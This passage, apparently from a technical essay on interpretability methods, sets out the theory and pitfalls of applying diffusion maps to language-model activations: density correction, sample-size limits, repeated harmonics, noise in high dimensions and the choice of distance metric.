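Most theorems about diffusion maps assume a manifold. They describe what the coordinates approach as the number of points grows and the bandwidth shrinks. Usually the manifold is smooth and of finite extent, and the points are independent draws from a smooth density *q* that is positive everywhere on it. Activations don't meet these conditions exactly. For example, tokens in the same sentence share a context, so 100,000 activations from 5,000 sentences amount to at most 5,000 independent draws. The theorems are still useful because a problem that appears under ideal conditions will probably persist under worse ones.

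### What the walk converges to

When there are many points and *ε* is small, one step of averaging with the transition matrix *P* changes a smooth function *f* by about *ε*/4 times

*Δf* + (2 − 2*α*) ∇log *q* · ∇*f*.

Trstanova and colleagues write the limit in this form, and Coifman and Lafon proved an equivalent one. The Laplace–Beltrami operator *Δ* describes how heat spreads over a curved surface. On a straight line it is the second derivative. By itself it corresponds to a walker with no preferred direction. The second term makes the walker drift along ∇log *q*, which points towards more crowded regions, and the factor 2 − 2*α* sets the strength of the drift.

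As Berry and Harlim (2014), in *Variable Bandwidth Diffusion Kernels*, point out, the drift also determines where the walker spends its time in the long run:

| *α* | Limit operator | Long-run time per unit of area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *Δf* + 2 ∇log *q* · ∇*f* | proportional to *q*² |
| ½ | *Δf* + ∇log *q* · ∇*f* | proportional to *q* |
| 1 | *Δf* | the same everywhere |

If the sampling is uniform, ∇log *q* is zero and *α* makes no difference. Otherwise, only *α* = 1 removes the effect of the density. Uniform sampling is hard to achieve in practice, and Coifman and Lafon warn against relying on it because the operator for *α* = 0 amplifies even slight variations in density.

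They demonstrated the difference on three closed curves in space, with points spread unevenly along each and supplied in no particular order. With *α* = 1, the first two coordinates mapped each curve to a perfect circle, and distance around the circle matched distance along the original curve. With *α* = 0, the map had corners where the points were dense.

Removing the density isn't always right. In a simulated molecule, the dense regions are the low-energy shapes, so the density is part of what chemists want to learn, and Trstanova and colleagues use *α* = ½ for that reason. For activations, the density depends on which prompts someone chose to include. Keeping it could be justified if the prompts were a fair sample of what a model's users send, but not if they came from whatever datasets were available.

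### How the mix of prompts can change the leading axis

The order of the axes depends on the functions that the limit operator multiplies by a negative constant, −*μ*. Each of these functions decays at rate *μ*, and the corresponding eigenvalue of *P* is about 1 − *εμ*/4, so the function that decays most slowly gives the leading axis. On an evenly sampled straight segment of length *L*, that function is cos(*πx*/*L*), which decays at rate (*π*/*L*)².

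Suppose a model's activations for film reviews vary in two perpendicular directions, with sentiment spanning 1.2 units and formality spanning 1. If the reviews cover both ranges evenly, the rates are 6.9 for sentiment and 9.9 for formality, so sentiment is the leading axis.

Now suppose the collection comes mostly from newspapers and text messages, so that the middle third of the formality scale has only a tenth of the density found elsewhere. Sentiment keeps its rate of 6.9. If the middle third has *r* times the density of the rest, the new rate for formality solves

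cos(√*μ* / 3) = 1 / (1 + *r*<sup>2−2*α*</sup>).

With *r* = 0.1, this gives a rate of 0.18 at *α* = 0 and 1.7 at *α* = ½, so formality becomes the leading axis in both cases. At *α* = 1, the rate is still 9.9 and sentiment still leads. The model and its activation for any given review are the same in every case. A researcher who used *α* = 0 would report a different main axis of variation because of where the reviews came from.

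The correction at *α* = 1 reweights existing points but can't supply missing ones. If the dataset has no reviews of middling formality, and the bandwidth is too narrow for the walker to cross the gap, formality will be the leading axis whatever the value of *α*. The correction also depends on an estimate of density, which is noisiest where points are scarce. Adding prompts on a new subject may also extend the manifold itself, which would change the axes even if the correction worked perfectly.

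### Adaptive kernels keep some of the density

Many implementations that use an adaptive kernel based on the *k*-th nearest neighbour normalise it only by dividing each row by its sum. This does not fully correct for uneven sampling, and a short calculation shows how much of the density remains.

In *d* dimensions, a small ball whose radius is the neighbour distance *ρ* has a volume proportional to *ρ<sup>d</sup>*, so it contains a number of points proportional to *nqρ<sup>d</sup>*. Setting that number equal to *k* shows that *ρ* is proportional to *q*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>. *Convergence of Graph Laplacian with kNN Self-tuned Kernels* (Cheng and Wu, 2020) proves that, once *ρ* is suitably scaled, the relative error of this approximation goes to zero everywhere on the manifold, as long as *k* grows with the sample size but more slowly.

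The link from a point *x* to a neighbour at *x* + *z* has weight exp(−‖*z*‖² / (*ερ*(*x*)*ρ*(*x* + *z*))). To leading order, three things make the weighted average of *f* differ from *f*(*x*):

- The function *f* bends, which contributes (*ερ*²/4) *Δf*.
- There are more neighbours on the crowded side, which contributes (*ερ*²/4) × 2 ∇log *q* · ∇*f*.
- Neighbours on the sparse side have wider bandwidths and therefore stronger links, which contributes (*ερ*²/4) × (*d* + 2) ∇log *ρ* · ∇*f*.

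The factor *d* + 2 comes from expanding the weight. A small change in *ρ* multiplies each link by about 1 + ‖*z*‖²(*z* · ∇log *ρ*)/(*ερ*²). For a Gaussian with variance *s*² in each of *d* directions, the product of ‖*z*‖² and the square of any one component of *z* has average (*d* + 2)*s*⁴. Here *s*² = *ερ*²/2.

Since *ρ* is proportional to *q*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>, ∇log *ρ* equals −(1/*d*) ∇log *q*. The two drift terms then add up to 2 − (*d* + 2)/*d* = 1 − 2/*d*, and the limit, apart from the constant *ε*/4, is

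*ρ*² [*Δf* + (1 − 2/*d*) ∇log *q* · ∇*f*].

This agrees with Berry and Harlim's general formula for a variable bandwidth, *Δf* + 2(1 − *α*) ∇log *q* · ∇*f* + (*d* + 2) ∇log *ρ* · ∇*f*, when *α* = 0 and *ρ* = *q*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>. They divide by *ρ*² when they define their operator, which removes the factor in front of the bracket. The factor remains if one only normalises the rows. Cheng and Wu reach the same bracket by a separate proof.

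On a two-dimensional surface, the eigenvectors still depend on the density, even though 1 − 2/*d* is zero and the drift disappears. This is because *ρ*² is then proportional to 1/*q*, so the walker takes longer steps through sparse regions. On a line, the eigenvectors are cos(*πu*), cos(2*πu*) and so on, where *u* is the fraction of points to the left of *x*, so the coordinates give each point's percentile in the collection and no other information about its position.

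Even so, the adaptive kernel can be a large improvement on *α* = 0. In the film-review example, where *d* = 2, sentiment still comes first after the thinning, but by a smaller margin. Formality's decay rate is now 1.11 times sentiment's, down from 1.44 times when the sampling was even. As *d* grows, the adaptive kernel's limit approaches the one for a fixed bandwidth with *α* = ½.

Under Berry and Harlim's formula, using the correction with *α* = ½ − 1/*d* and then dividing row *i* of *P* − *I* by *ρ<sub>i</sub>*², where *I* is the identity matrix, would remove the density altogether. This requires knowing *d*. Cheng and Wu propose another normalisation that doesn't require *d*, and support it with numerical experiments. Jones and Lanners deliberately keep the density because, they argue, it makes their basis functions more "data-driven". The choice matters less for the gradients and curvature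 they compute, because a leftover drift term cancels out of the basic local quantity from which the others follow, as Jones (2024) explains in *Manifold Diffusion Geometry*. This term doesn't cancel out of the eigenvectors that make up a diffusion map.

The adaptive kernel helps most in sparse regions. With a fixed bandwidth, Cheng and Wu's bound on the random error scales with the density *q* as *q*<sup>−1/2</sup>, so it is ten times larger where the density is a hundred times lower. With the adaptive kernel, the corresponding factor is *q*<sup>1/*d*</sup>, which shrinks as the density falls. They also found the adaptive version more stable on pictures of handwritten digits from sparse parts of the dataset.

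Berry and Harlim prove convergence for one smooth function at one point at a time. They note that this doesn't imply that the eigenvectors converge, although theirs matched the expected functions well in numerical tests. For graphs that link nearest neighbours, *Improved spectral convergence rates for graph Laplacians on epsilon-graphs and k-NN graphs* (2019) gives convergence rates for the eigenvectors, provided that the number of neighbours scales suitably with the sample size. Guarantees of this kind don't cover a fixed number of neighbours, such as ten, used whatever the sample size.

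### How many activations are enough

With a finite sample, the bandwidth can't shrink indefinitely, because each average would then rest on a handful of neighbours. For even sampling, Trstanova and colleagues quote an error of order

*ε* + *n*<sup>−1/2</sup> *ε*<sup>−1/2−*d*/4</sup>

in the operator. The two terms are equal when *ε* = *n*<sup>−2/(*d*+6)</sup>, so that is also roughly the smallest error one can get. The intrinsic dimension *d* is in the exponent, which is bad news for anyone with a high-dimensional manifold.

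*Eigen-convergence of Gaussian kernelized graph Laplacian by manifold heat interpolation* (Cheng and Wu, 2021; the same Cheng but a different Wu) shows that with this bandwidth, eigenvalues and eigenvectors both converge at the rate *n*<sup>−2/(*d*+6)</sup>, ignoring logarithmic factors. A narrower bandwidth improves the rate for eigenvalues to *n*<sup>−2/(*d*+4)</sup>, but the guarantee for eigenvectors then weakens to *n*<sup>−1/(*d*+4)</sup>. The results also hold for uneven sampling with the full density correction, *α* = 1.

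A better algorithm wouldn't help much. *Minimax Rates for the Estimation of Eigenpairs of Weighted Laplace-Beltrami Operators* (García Trillos, Li and Venkatraman, 2025) proves that, for a closely related operator, no method can estimate the eigenvalues and eigenvectors from *n* points with a worst-case error that shrinks faster than *n*<sup>−2/(*d*+4)</sup>. This error includes errors in the slopes of the eigenvectors. Eigenvectors computed from a graph achieve this rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the manifold and the density are slightly smoother than the lower bound requires. The paper also assumes a gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, because without one the individual axes aren't well defined.

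The middle column of the table gives the number of points in a grid that covers a cube of side 1 at a spacing of 0.1. The last column gives the factor by which the sample has to grow to halve the error, if the error shrinks at the best possible rate.

| Intrinsic dimension | Points at spacing 0.1 | Growth needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.7 times |
| 2 | 100 | 8 times |
| 3 | 1,000 | 11 times |
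| 5 | 100,000 | 23 times |
| 10 | 10 billion | 128 times |

Even 100,000 activations, a large sample for this method, would form a grid with only about three points per side if spread over a ten-dimensional cube, which is hardly enough to tell a curve from a straight line. Jones makes a similar estimate for noisy data. Fifty points are enough to identify a circle, so a sphere would need perhaps 2,500 and its three-dimensional counterpart perhaps 125,000. Jones concludes that the question of robustly recovering a shape from data only makes sense when the intrinsic dimension is low.

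These figures depend on the intrinsic dimension, not the length of the activation vector, so a wide model isn't a problem in itself. But when noise can move points off the manifold, the convergence rate depends on the dimension of the surrounding space, according to *Spectral Convergence Rate of Graph Laplacian* (2015).

The rates also describe the worst case, and the error can fall faster on an easy problem. In a one-dimensional example with up to a million simulated points, Trstanova and colleagues found that the average error in the first five eigenfunctions fell as *n*<sup>−1/2</sup>, a little faster than the worst-case rate of *n*<sup>−2/5</sup>.

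A researcher also may not need the whole manifold. Coifman and Lafon argue that small displacements of the data points do little harm as long as they are smaller than √*ε*. They added random noise to a helix, and the map still put the points on a perfect circle. Minor factors of variation could act like that noise. If activations vary a lot in one direction and slightly in nine others, setting √*ε* larger than the variation in those nine may let a modest sample reveal the first. The map would then show almost nothing about the other nine, so this works only for a researcher who needs just the largest factor.

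### Repeated harmonics and horseshoes

The order of the axes can mislead even when the sample is unlimited and perfectly uniform. On a segment of length *L*, the eigenfunctions are cos(*πx*/*L*), cos(2*πx*/*L*), cos(3*πx*/*L*) and so on, which all describe the same variable, the position *x* along the segment. *Spectral Self-supervised Feature Selection* (2024) illustrates these functions with eigenvectors computed from 100, 1,000 and 3,000 points on an interval.

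A rectangle has two variables, and its eigenfunctions are products of a cosine in each. If the rectangle is 4 units long and 1 unit wide, the rates are

*μ* = *π*² (*m*²/16 + *k*²),

where *m* counts half-waves along the length and *k* counts them across the width. In units of *π*², the slowest are:

| Pattern | Rate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 1, *k* = 0 | 0.0625 | length |
| *m* = 2, *k* = 0 | 0.25 | length again |
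| *m* = 3, *k* = 0 | 0.5625 | length again |
| *m* = 4, *k* = 0 | 1 | length again |
| *m* = 0, *k* = 1 | 1 | width |

The first three axes all describe length. Width and the fourth length pattern have equal rates, so they share fourth place, and the algorithm may return any mixture of the two. PCA ranks width second, with 6% of the variance against 94% for length. In general, if a rectangle is *a* times as long as it is wide, every length pattern with *m* below *a* comes before width.

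The eigenvalues don't reveal this. With *ε* = 0.1, the first four non-trivial ones are about 0.985, 0.940, 0.870 and 0.781, and the decline is smooth even where a new variable enters. Beier found the same difficulty with social-science data. Unlike PCA's eigenvalues, a diffusion map's don't indicate which components matter, so Beier looked for the polynomial patterns that one-dimensional data produce.

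These patterns exist because every harmonic can be computed from the first one, much like the repeats on the ring of twelve points. Plotting the second coordinate against the first gives a parabola, and plotting the third against the first gives a cubic. The parabola's arch is known as a horseshoe. In 2008, Persi Diaconis, Sharad Goel and Susan Holmes analysed horseshoes in the 2005 roll-call votes of the US House of Representatives. They showed that the shape arises when the data have an underlying order and only the distances between close neighbours are reliable. The arch is therefore weak evidence for a second political dimension.

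In interpretability work, a harmonic can be mistaken for a separate concept because it can have a convincing name. Suppose reviews lie on a single line from scathing to glowing. The second coordinate is high at both ends and low in the middle, so it would correlate well with "strength of opinion". Although this is a real property of the reviews that human raters would probably confirm, it is a function of sentiment, so its appearance as an axis is no evidence that the model represents it separately.

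Two remedies check whether a coordinate adds new information. In 2018, Dsilva and colleagues set out the test that Thiem and colleagues use, which predicts each eigenvector from the earlier ones. On the rectangle, it would reject the second and third coordinates and accept the fourth. In 2019, Chen and Meilă proposed choosing the whole set of coordinates together. Their criterion favours sets that change in independent directions at each point and penalises patterns that oscillate quickly.

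Both remedies can select only from the eigenvectors already computed. If one factor extends 50 times as far as another, 49 harmonics of the longer factor come before the shorter factor appears, and a researcher who stops at 20 eigenvectors will miss it. Later eigenvectors are also harder to estimate because they oscillate faster. García Trillos and colleagues prove a lower bound for estimating the *l*-th eigenvalue and eigenvector together, which grows in proportion to *l*<sup>2/*d*</sup>.

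None of this matters much when the factors have similar extents. Coifman and Lafon ran the method on pictures of the word "3D" seen from different angles, and the first two coordinates recovered the two angles of rotation. Presumably, the two angles changed the pictures by similar amounts.

### Activations as sums of many factors

A language model's activations probably combine many factors whose sizes differ widely. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe an activation as a sum of points, each on its own small manifold:

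*h* = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*m*<sub>1</sub>) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(*m*<sub>2</sub>) + …

Here *m<sub>i</sub>* is a position on the manifold for concept *i*, the map *f<sub>i</sub>* places it in activation space, and only a few concepts contribute to any one activation. This description reduces to the linear representation hypothesis if every manifold is a ray. They offer it as a working model and don't claim that real networks follow it. In support, they found curved arrangements for days, colours, ages and temperatures in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, but for each one they wrote prompts in which mainly that concept varied. In unselected text, many factors vary at once, and a diffusion map has to handle them all together.

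In the simplest case, the factors occupy perpendicular subspaces, every factor is always active, and their values are independent across the prompts. The squared distance between two activations is then the sum of the squared distances for each factor. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, the Gaussian kernel is a product of one kernel per factor. Each eigenvector is therefore a product of one eigenvector per factor, and its decay rate is the sum of their decay rates. As on the rectangle, the largest factor and its harmonics come first, followed by products of those harmonics with the patterns of the next factor.

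Take three invented factors: a straight one of length 20, a circular one of radius 2, and another straight one of length 2. The decay rates are 0.0247*m*² for the long factor and 0.25*k*² for the circle, where each *k* above zero gives a sine and a cosine. The short factor has a lowest rate of 2.47. Counting the combinations of the first two factors that decay more slowly than 2.47 gives:

| Waves round the circle (*k*) | Slower patterns |
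|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 |

So 51 coordinates come before the short factor, which ties for 52nd place with the tenth harmonic of the long one. In PCA it would come fourth, after one direction for the long factor and two for the circle. For factors like these, the non-linear method is far worse than PCA at listing what varies, but better at showing that the second factor is a circle, because the method's fourth and fifth coordinates trace the circle on their own.

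Diffusion maps rank factors by their extent in activation space, which depends on the choice of metric and may have little to do with how much a factor affects the output. For example, if a model encoded a token's position in the text on a much larger scale than sentiment, position and its harmonics would fill the leading axes. A researcher could try to prevent this by holding position constant or rescaling, but would have to know in advance which factor to suppress.

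Factors that are either present or absent behave differently. Suppose a feature adds a fixed vector of length *g* to half of the activations, independently of everything else. Its eigenvalue is

(1 − *e*<sup>−*g*²/*ε*</sup>) / (1 + *e*<sup>−*g*²/*ε*</sup>).

With *ε* = 1 and *g* = 2, this is 0.964, so the feature would come third in the example above, between the second and third harmonics of the long factor. With *g* = 3, it is 0.9998 and the feature comes first, although its variance is about a fifteenth of the long factor's. A clean gap a few bandwidths wide is enough to make a feature the leading axis, so a diffusion map may be better at finding distinct categories than at listing continuous variables.

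Real activations are likely to depart from the simple case. With superposition, the subspaces overlap and the squared distances no longer add up exactly. Factors also tend to vary together across prompts. For example, angry reviews may be shorter than contented ones, and an axis may then follow the combination of anger and length. And if only a few factors are active at a time, the activations lie on pieces with different dimensions, which together don't form a manifold. The leading axes might then mostly reflect which factors are active, with the values of those factors appearing only in much later coordinates.

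The dimensions of independent factors also add up, so five factors with two dimensions each make a ten-dimensional set. By the earlier arithmetic, covering it at a spacing of 0.1 would take 10 billion points. No realistic sample would be large enough to find the short factor in 52nd place unless the prompts held most of the other factors fixed.

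## Theory and simulation: distances between high-dimensional activations

A diffusion map depends on short distances more than most methods do, because its kernel discards long ones. The whole map therefore depends on which activations count as close neighbours. PCA uses all the pairs, so an error in one distance has little effect on the result. A diffusion map can tolerate a few links between the wrong activations, but not if most of its links are wrong. In a space with thousands of coordinates, most links can be wrong even when the noise in each coordinate is tiny.

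### How small noise swamps short distances

"Noise" here means the many small factors that differ from one text to the next and that the researcher isn't looking for. It doesn't mean random error, because a language model computes the same activation every time it reads the same text, apart from rounding.

Suppose activations have 4,096 entries, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05. The difference between two activations then has a noise variance of 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 in each entry. Over 4,096 entries, the noise adds 20.5 to the squared distance on average, with a standard deviation of √(4,096 × 2 × 0.005²) = 0.45.

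The 20.5 does little harm by itself, because it is nearly the same for every pair. If *s* is the true squared distance, then

exp(−(*s* + 20.5)/*ε*) = exp(−20.5/*ε*) × exp(−*s*/*ε*),

and dividing each row by its sum removes the constant factor. This works only if activations have no links to themselves. A self-link has a similarity of 1, while at *ε* = 1 the noise cuts the similarity between two otherwise identical activations to about a billionth. Even with 100,000 such twins, the walker would leave its starting point about once in 7,000 steps.

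The spread of 0.45 is harder to deal with. If an activation has one neighbour at a true distance of 0.2 and another at 0.5, their squared distances differ by only 0.21, so the farther one will look nearer about 35% of the time. A nearest-neighbour cut-off makes this worse because it favours activations whose noise makes them look closer. If 10,000 activations are about equally close and the cut-off keeps ten, those ten will be the ones whose noise lowered the squared distance by more than 1. An activation at a true distance of 1 could then displace a near-duplicate with average noise.

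The noise also sets a lower limit on the bandwidth. At *ε* = 1, a typical fluctuation changes a link by a factor of 1.6, which the eigenvectors can tolerate because they average over enough links. At *ε* = 0.1, the factor is about 90. Structure much finer than the bandwidth limit is lost, however many activations the researcher collects. Coifman and Lafon's condition, that noise should displace points by less than √*ε*, is stricter. Noise moves each activation here by about 3.2, so the condition would require an *ε* above 10.

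### When the map turns into PCA

Raising *ε* also has a drawback. If the researcher sets it to the typical squared distance, about 21 here, and the true squared distances are around 0.5, the exponents differ from pair to pair by only a few hundredths. The exponential is nearly linear over so short a range, so the map comes close to PCA, as Beier's did on the Swiss roll.

*The spectrum of kernel random matrices* (El Karoui, 2010) proves a general version of this for high-dimensional data with about as many coordinates as points and bounded variance in every direction. The squared distances between such points, divided by the number of coordinates, are all nearly equal. A smooth kernel is almost linear over the small interval containing these distances, so the kernel matrix behaves like a shifted and rescaled covariance matrix. *The spectrum of random kernel matrices* (2012) extends the result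 to rougher kernels. This undermines the usual reason for using a kernel, which is to find structure that a linear method would miss.

*On information plus noise kernel random matrices* (El Karoui, 2010) gives a more encouraging result for points that lie on a low-dimensional structure, with added high-dimensional noise of about the same overall size as the signal. If the noise is spread over many directions and equally strong for every point, the kernel matrix behaves like one computed from the clean points with a slightly different kernel. For a Gaussian kernel, the only difference is the constant factor above.

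The two results are compatible once signal strength is taken into account. *Impact of signal-to-noise ratio and bandwidth on graph Laplacian spectrum* (Ding and Wu, 2020) analyses cases where the signal's variance grows at different rates as the numbers of points and coordinates increase. When it grows more slowly than the total noise variance over all coordinates, the kernel matrix carries little information about the clean kernel and again resembles the matrix behind PCA. When it grows at least as fast, the kernel matrix approximates the clean kernel matrix, given a suitable bandwidth. In the example, the total noise variance is 4,096 × 0.0025 = 10.24. The theorems concern growth rates and don't give an exact threshold, but a variable with a standard deviation of 3 would be near the favourable range and one with a standard deviation of 0.5 far below it.

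Ding and Wu find that only about the first log *n* eigenvalues of the kernel matrix are informative, even with a strong one-dimensional signal and a bandwidth chosen to match it. For 100,000 activations, log *n* is about 12. The constant multiplying log *n* is unknown, but the result makes it less likely that the fiftieth eigenvector would reveal a minor factor.

### Reducing the noise

These results assume independent noise in every coordinate, which real activations may not have. El Karoui gives the general formulas for Gaussian noise with covariance matrix *Σ*. The noise adds 2 trace(*Σ*) to the squared distance on average, with variance 8 trace(*Σ*²). If the same total noise occupied only 100 directions, the average increase would still be 20.5, but the standard deviation would rise from 0.45 to 2.9. With ten directions, it would rise to 9.2. Distances would then vary a great deal from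 pair to pair, and the argument for linearity would fail.

This answers the objection about PCA, but it makes the problem with neighbours worse. Noise in ten directions adds ten factors of variation, each far larger than the small variable the researcher wants to find, so they will fill the leading axes.

Another remedy is to project the activations onto their first 50 or so principal components before computing distances. This cuts the amount that independent noise adds to each squared distance from 20.5 to about 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The true figures are a little higher, because PCA favours directions where the noise happened to be large. PCA can find a variable with a standard deviation of 0.5 because the variable's variance, 0.25, is much larger than the noise variance in a single direction, 0.0025. Without the projection, the distances used by the kernel include noise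 from every direction, with a total variance of 10.24.

Projection takes little compute and is probably worth doing, but the diffusion map can then find only structure that the linear projection preserves. A curved structure survives if it lies within the leading components, but a variable with less variance than the fiftieth component mostly disappears.

The last remedy deals with noise that is stronger for some activations than for others, which El Karoui's simple result doesn't cover. Landa, Coifman and Kluger (2020), in *Doubly-Stochastic Normalization of the Gaussian Kernel is Robust to Heteroskedastic Noise*, start from the observation that in many dimensions the squared distance approaches

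‖*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x<sub>j</sub>*‖² + *N<sub>i</sub>* + *N<sub>j</sub>*,

where *N<sub>i</sub>* is the expected squared length of the noise at point *i*. The noise therefore multiplies the similarity by exp(−*N<sub>i</sub>*/*ε*) and by exp(−*N<sub>j</sub>*/*ε*). Dividing row *i* by its sum cancels the first factor but not the second. If one activation's noise is 0.06 per entry and another's is 0.05, then at *ε* = 1 a walker is about 90 times less likely to step to the noisier one from an equal true distance.

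Landa and colleagues instead look for one positive number *d<sub>i</sub>* per point such that the matrix with entries *d<sub>i</sub>K<sub>ij</sub>d<sub>j</sub>* has rows and columns that all add up to 1. Each *d<sub>i</sub>* absorbs any factor attached to its point alone. After self-links are set to zero, a short algorithm finds these numbers by repeated rescaling. For a fixed number of points, they prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of coordinates, provided the noise doesn't concentrate in a few directions. The leading eigenvectors were also robust in simulations where the noise level varied along the manifold.

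Without self-links, the density correction with *α* = 1 already cancels each point's own noise factor and leaves only an average over its neighbours' factors. Doubly stochastic scaling cancels that average too, but its scaling factors *d<sub>i</sub>* are close to *q<sub>i</sub>*<sup>−1/2</sup>, as with *α* = ½, so the sampling density again has some influence. This scaling can't help with low-rank noise, which its theorem excludes.

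### Large coordinates, cones and normalisation

In many transformers, a few coordinates have far more variance than the rest, and the activations lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts produce vectors that point in similar directions. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) lists more than half a dozen earlier studies that report one or both patterns. Some of the high-variance coordinates hold structured content, so researchers can't safely delete them.

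Normalisation also complicates the choice of distance. Llama and Gemma models divide the residual stream vector by its root-mean-square size and multiply each entry by a learned constant before passing it to a layer. Two activations that differ only in length therefore give that layer the same input. Their lengths still affect later layers, because adding the same vector to both changes the direction of the shorter one more. The learned constants can also shrink a coordinate that is huge in the raw activation.

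These features can lead three common distances to three different answers. Suppose activations have three entries. The first is a large coordinate with mean 30 and standard deviation 3. The second tracks the verdict of a film review, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the third tracks irony, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The entries are uncorrelated. Euclidean distance uses them as they are, cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and whitened distance first divides each entry by its standard deviation. From activation A at (30, 1, 0), the distances are:

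| Activation | Euclidean | Cosine | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, at (30, 1, 0.3) | **0.3** | 0.00005 | 3.0 |
| C, at (36, 1.2, 0) | 6.0 | **0** | 2.0 |
| D, at (31.5, 1.5, 0) | 1.6 | 0.0001 | **0.7** |

B is nearest to A by Euclidean distance, despite differing greatly in irony, because irony has a small scale. C is nearest by cosine distance because it is a longer copy of A. D is nearest by whitened distance, which counts a difference as large only if it is large for that entry. The cosine distances are all tiny because the first entry makes every vector point in nearly the same direction. Subtracting the mean first changes these distances to 0.04, 0.80 and 0.29, and B becomes the nearest instead of C.

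Whitening can be the worst choice in 4,096 dimensions, although it seems the fairest in three. It gives every direction a variance of 1, including directions that contain only noise. The average squared distance becomes 8,192, and each variable contributes only 2 of that. El Karoui proved that the kernel becomes linear for this kind of data. Researchers who whiten therefore usually keep only the leading components or add a constant to each variance before rescaling.

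### Whether token embeddings lie on a manifold

Short distances also show whether the data look like a manifold. On a *d*-dimensional manifold, the number of points within a small radius *r* of a given point grows as *r<sup>d</sup>*, so a log-log plot of the count against the radius is a straight line with slope *d*. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) built a statistical test on this relationship in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* and applied it to the token embeddings of GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

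A significant change of slope around a token is evidence against a manifold. The test also covers a looser structure called a fibre bundle, which can have more dimensions close up than from further away, as a rope does. For a fibre bundle, the slope can fall as the radius grows, and only a rise is evidence against the structure. Any finite set of points lies on some smooth surface if the surface can bend sharply enough, so the test assumes a limit on curvature. A rejection therefore means that the neighbourhood is either irregular or too sharply curved.

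All four models had tokens whose neighbourhoods failed the manifold test at a significance level of 0.001, and all except Pythia also had tokens that failed the fibre-bundle test. In GPT-2, the irregular tokens can appear only at the beginning of a word. In Pythia, nearly all of them were word fragments or other short strings with little meaning of their own. Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies but different patterns of irregular tokens, so the irregularities must come partly from training.

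The slopes also show how little the distances can vary. Robinson and colleagues estimate about 53 dimensions around the token "#" in GPT-2. If that slope held at every radius, a radius containing the whole vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would be only 23% larger than one containing a single token.

A diffusion map does not reveal any of this, because the algorithm returns coordinates for any set of points. Robinson and colleagues also report apparent pinch points in Mistral's embeddings, where the set narrows between two wider parts. A random walk is slow to cross a pinch point, so the leading axis could simply reflect which side of it a token is on.

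These results concern embeddings, while most interpretability work uses activations from later layers. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, argues that the layers organise activations onto a smooth manifold even if the embeddings don't lie on one. In six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, Mabrok estimates an intrinsic dimension of 1% to 3% of the number of entries in the activation vector, and finds curvature consistent with a smooth surface. This is encouraging, but a low-dimensional set can still have cusps and pinch points. Robinson and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the embeddings persist into the output of a generic transformer. Dimension estimates alone can't establish whether activations in later layers lie on a smooth manifold. Testing local slopes in those layers would be more informative.

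### A network can stretch a variable

A network can write a variable more strongly in one layer and read it more weakly in later ones without changing its output, as in Cain's experiment with image classifiers. A variable's size in activation space, and therefore its place among the diffusion coordinates, depends partly on chance during training.

Normalisation layers restrict this freedom, because stretching one variable changes the length by which they divide. Rotations are still exactly harmless and preserve Euclidean distances, which is an argument for using Euclidean distance. But the restriction is weak for any variable that makes up a small part of the activation. If sentiment accounts for 0.1% of the squared length, doubling its scale increases the length by only about 0.15%. A small variable can have almost any scale, so no metric gives it a neutral weight.

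Some training methods do fix the scale. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) study a method that trains a network to represent two views of the same scene similarly while keeping the overall distribution of its representations Gaussian. They prove that if the true variables behind the data are independent Gaussians that change in a simple way between views, the best representation equals those variables up to a rotation or reflection. Euclidean distance between representations then equals the distance between states of the world. Within the class of worlds they consider, only a Gaussian distribution of the variables gives this guarantee. Ordinary language-model training rewards only next-token prediction and has no comparable constraint.

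### Matching the activations of two networks

A metric can also be designed to undo the stretching. In 2008, Amit Singer and Ronald Coifman proposed measuring how much the observations vary when the underlying state changes slightly, and using that as the local unit of length. Bertalan, Dietrich and Kevrekidis (2020), in *Transformations between deep neural networks*, applied the idea to activations. For each input *i*, they generate a cloud of slightly altered inputs, run the network on them and compute the covariance matrix *C<sub>i</sub>* of the resulting activations. The squared distance between activations *y<sub>i</sub>* and *y<sub>j</sub>* is

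(*y<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>j</sub>*)<sup>T</sup> (*C<sub>i</sub>*<sup>−1</sup> + *C<sub>j</sub>*<sup>−1</sup>) (*y<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>j</sub>*).

This is a Mahalanobis distance, which is a whitened distance with a separate covariance for each neighbourhood. If one network represents a variable *x* as 3*x* and another as *x*/2, the squared differences and the variances are both 36 times larger in the first network, so the two distances are equal.

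Bertalan and colleagues built a diffusion map of each network with this distance, then looked for a rotation or reflection that would turn one map into the other. In one experiment, two small networks learned the same function from differently scaled inputs, related by a wavy curve. The two maps differed by an irregular distortion when built with Euclidean distance, but with the Mahalanobis distance they were nearly identical apart from a flip of sign. Recording three neurons from each network was enough to get this match.

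The most elaborate experiment used two image autoencoders, which compress a picture and then reconstruct it. One was trained on pictures of a rotating model horse taken from above, and the other on pictures taken from below. The experimenters took a picture from the first set, found its place on the first network's map, moved to the matching place on the second network's map, and decoded that into the second network's view of the horse. The only matching images they needed were two known pairs, which settled the sign.

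The inputs in these experiments varied in only one or two dimensions, and the experimenters could make small changes to them that were consistent across both networks. They describe making such consistent changes as an open challenge. It would be harder with a language model because text has no obvious smallest change. Someone would have to decide whether swapping a synonym is a smaller step than changing a tense, and that decision would determine the metric.

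The metric also discards evidence about the network, because it recovers the geometry of the inputs regardless of how the network transformed them. If a model stretched its activations along sentiment because many of its later layers use it, the metric would remove that stretching. This makes the metric ideal for deciding whether two networks represent the same inputs, but much less useful for finding which variables dominate in one network.

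### Metrics drawn from the model's outputs

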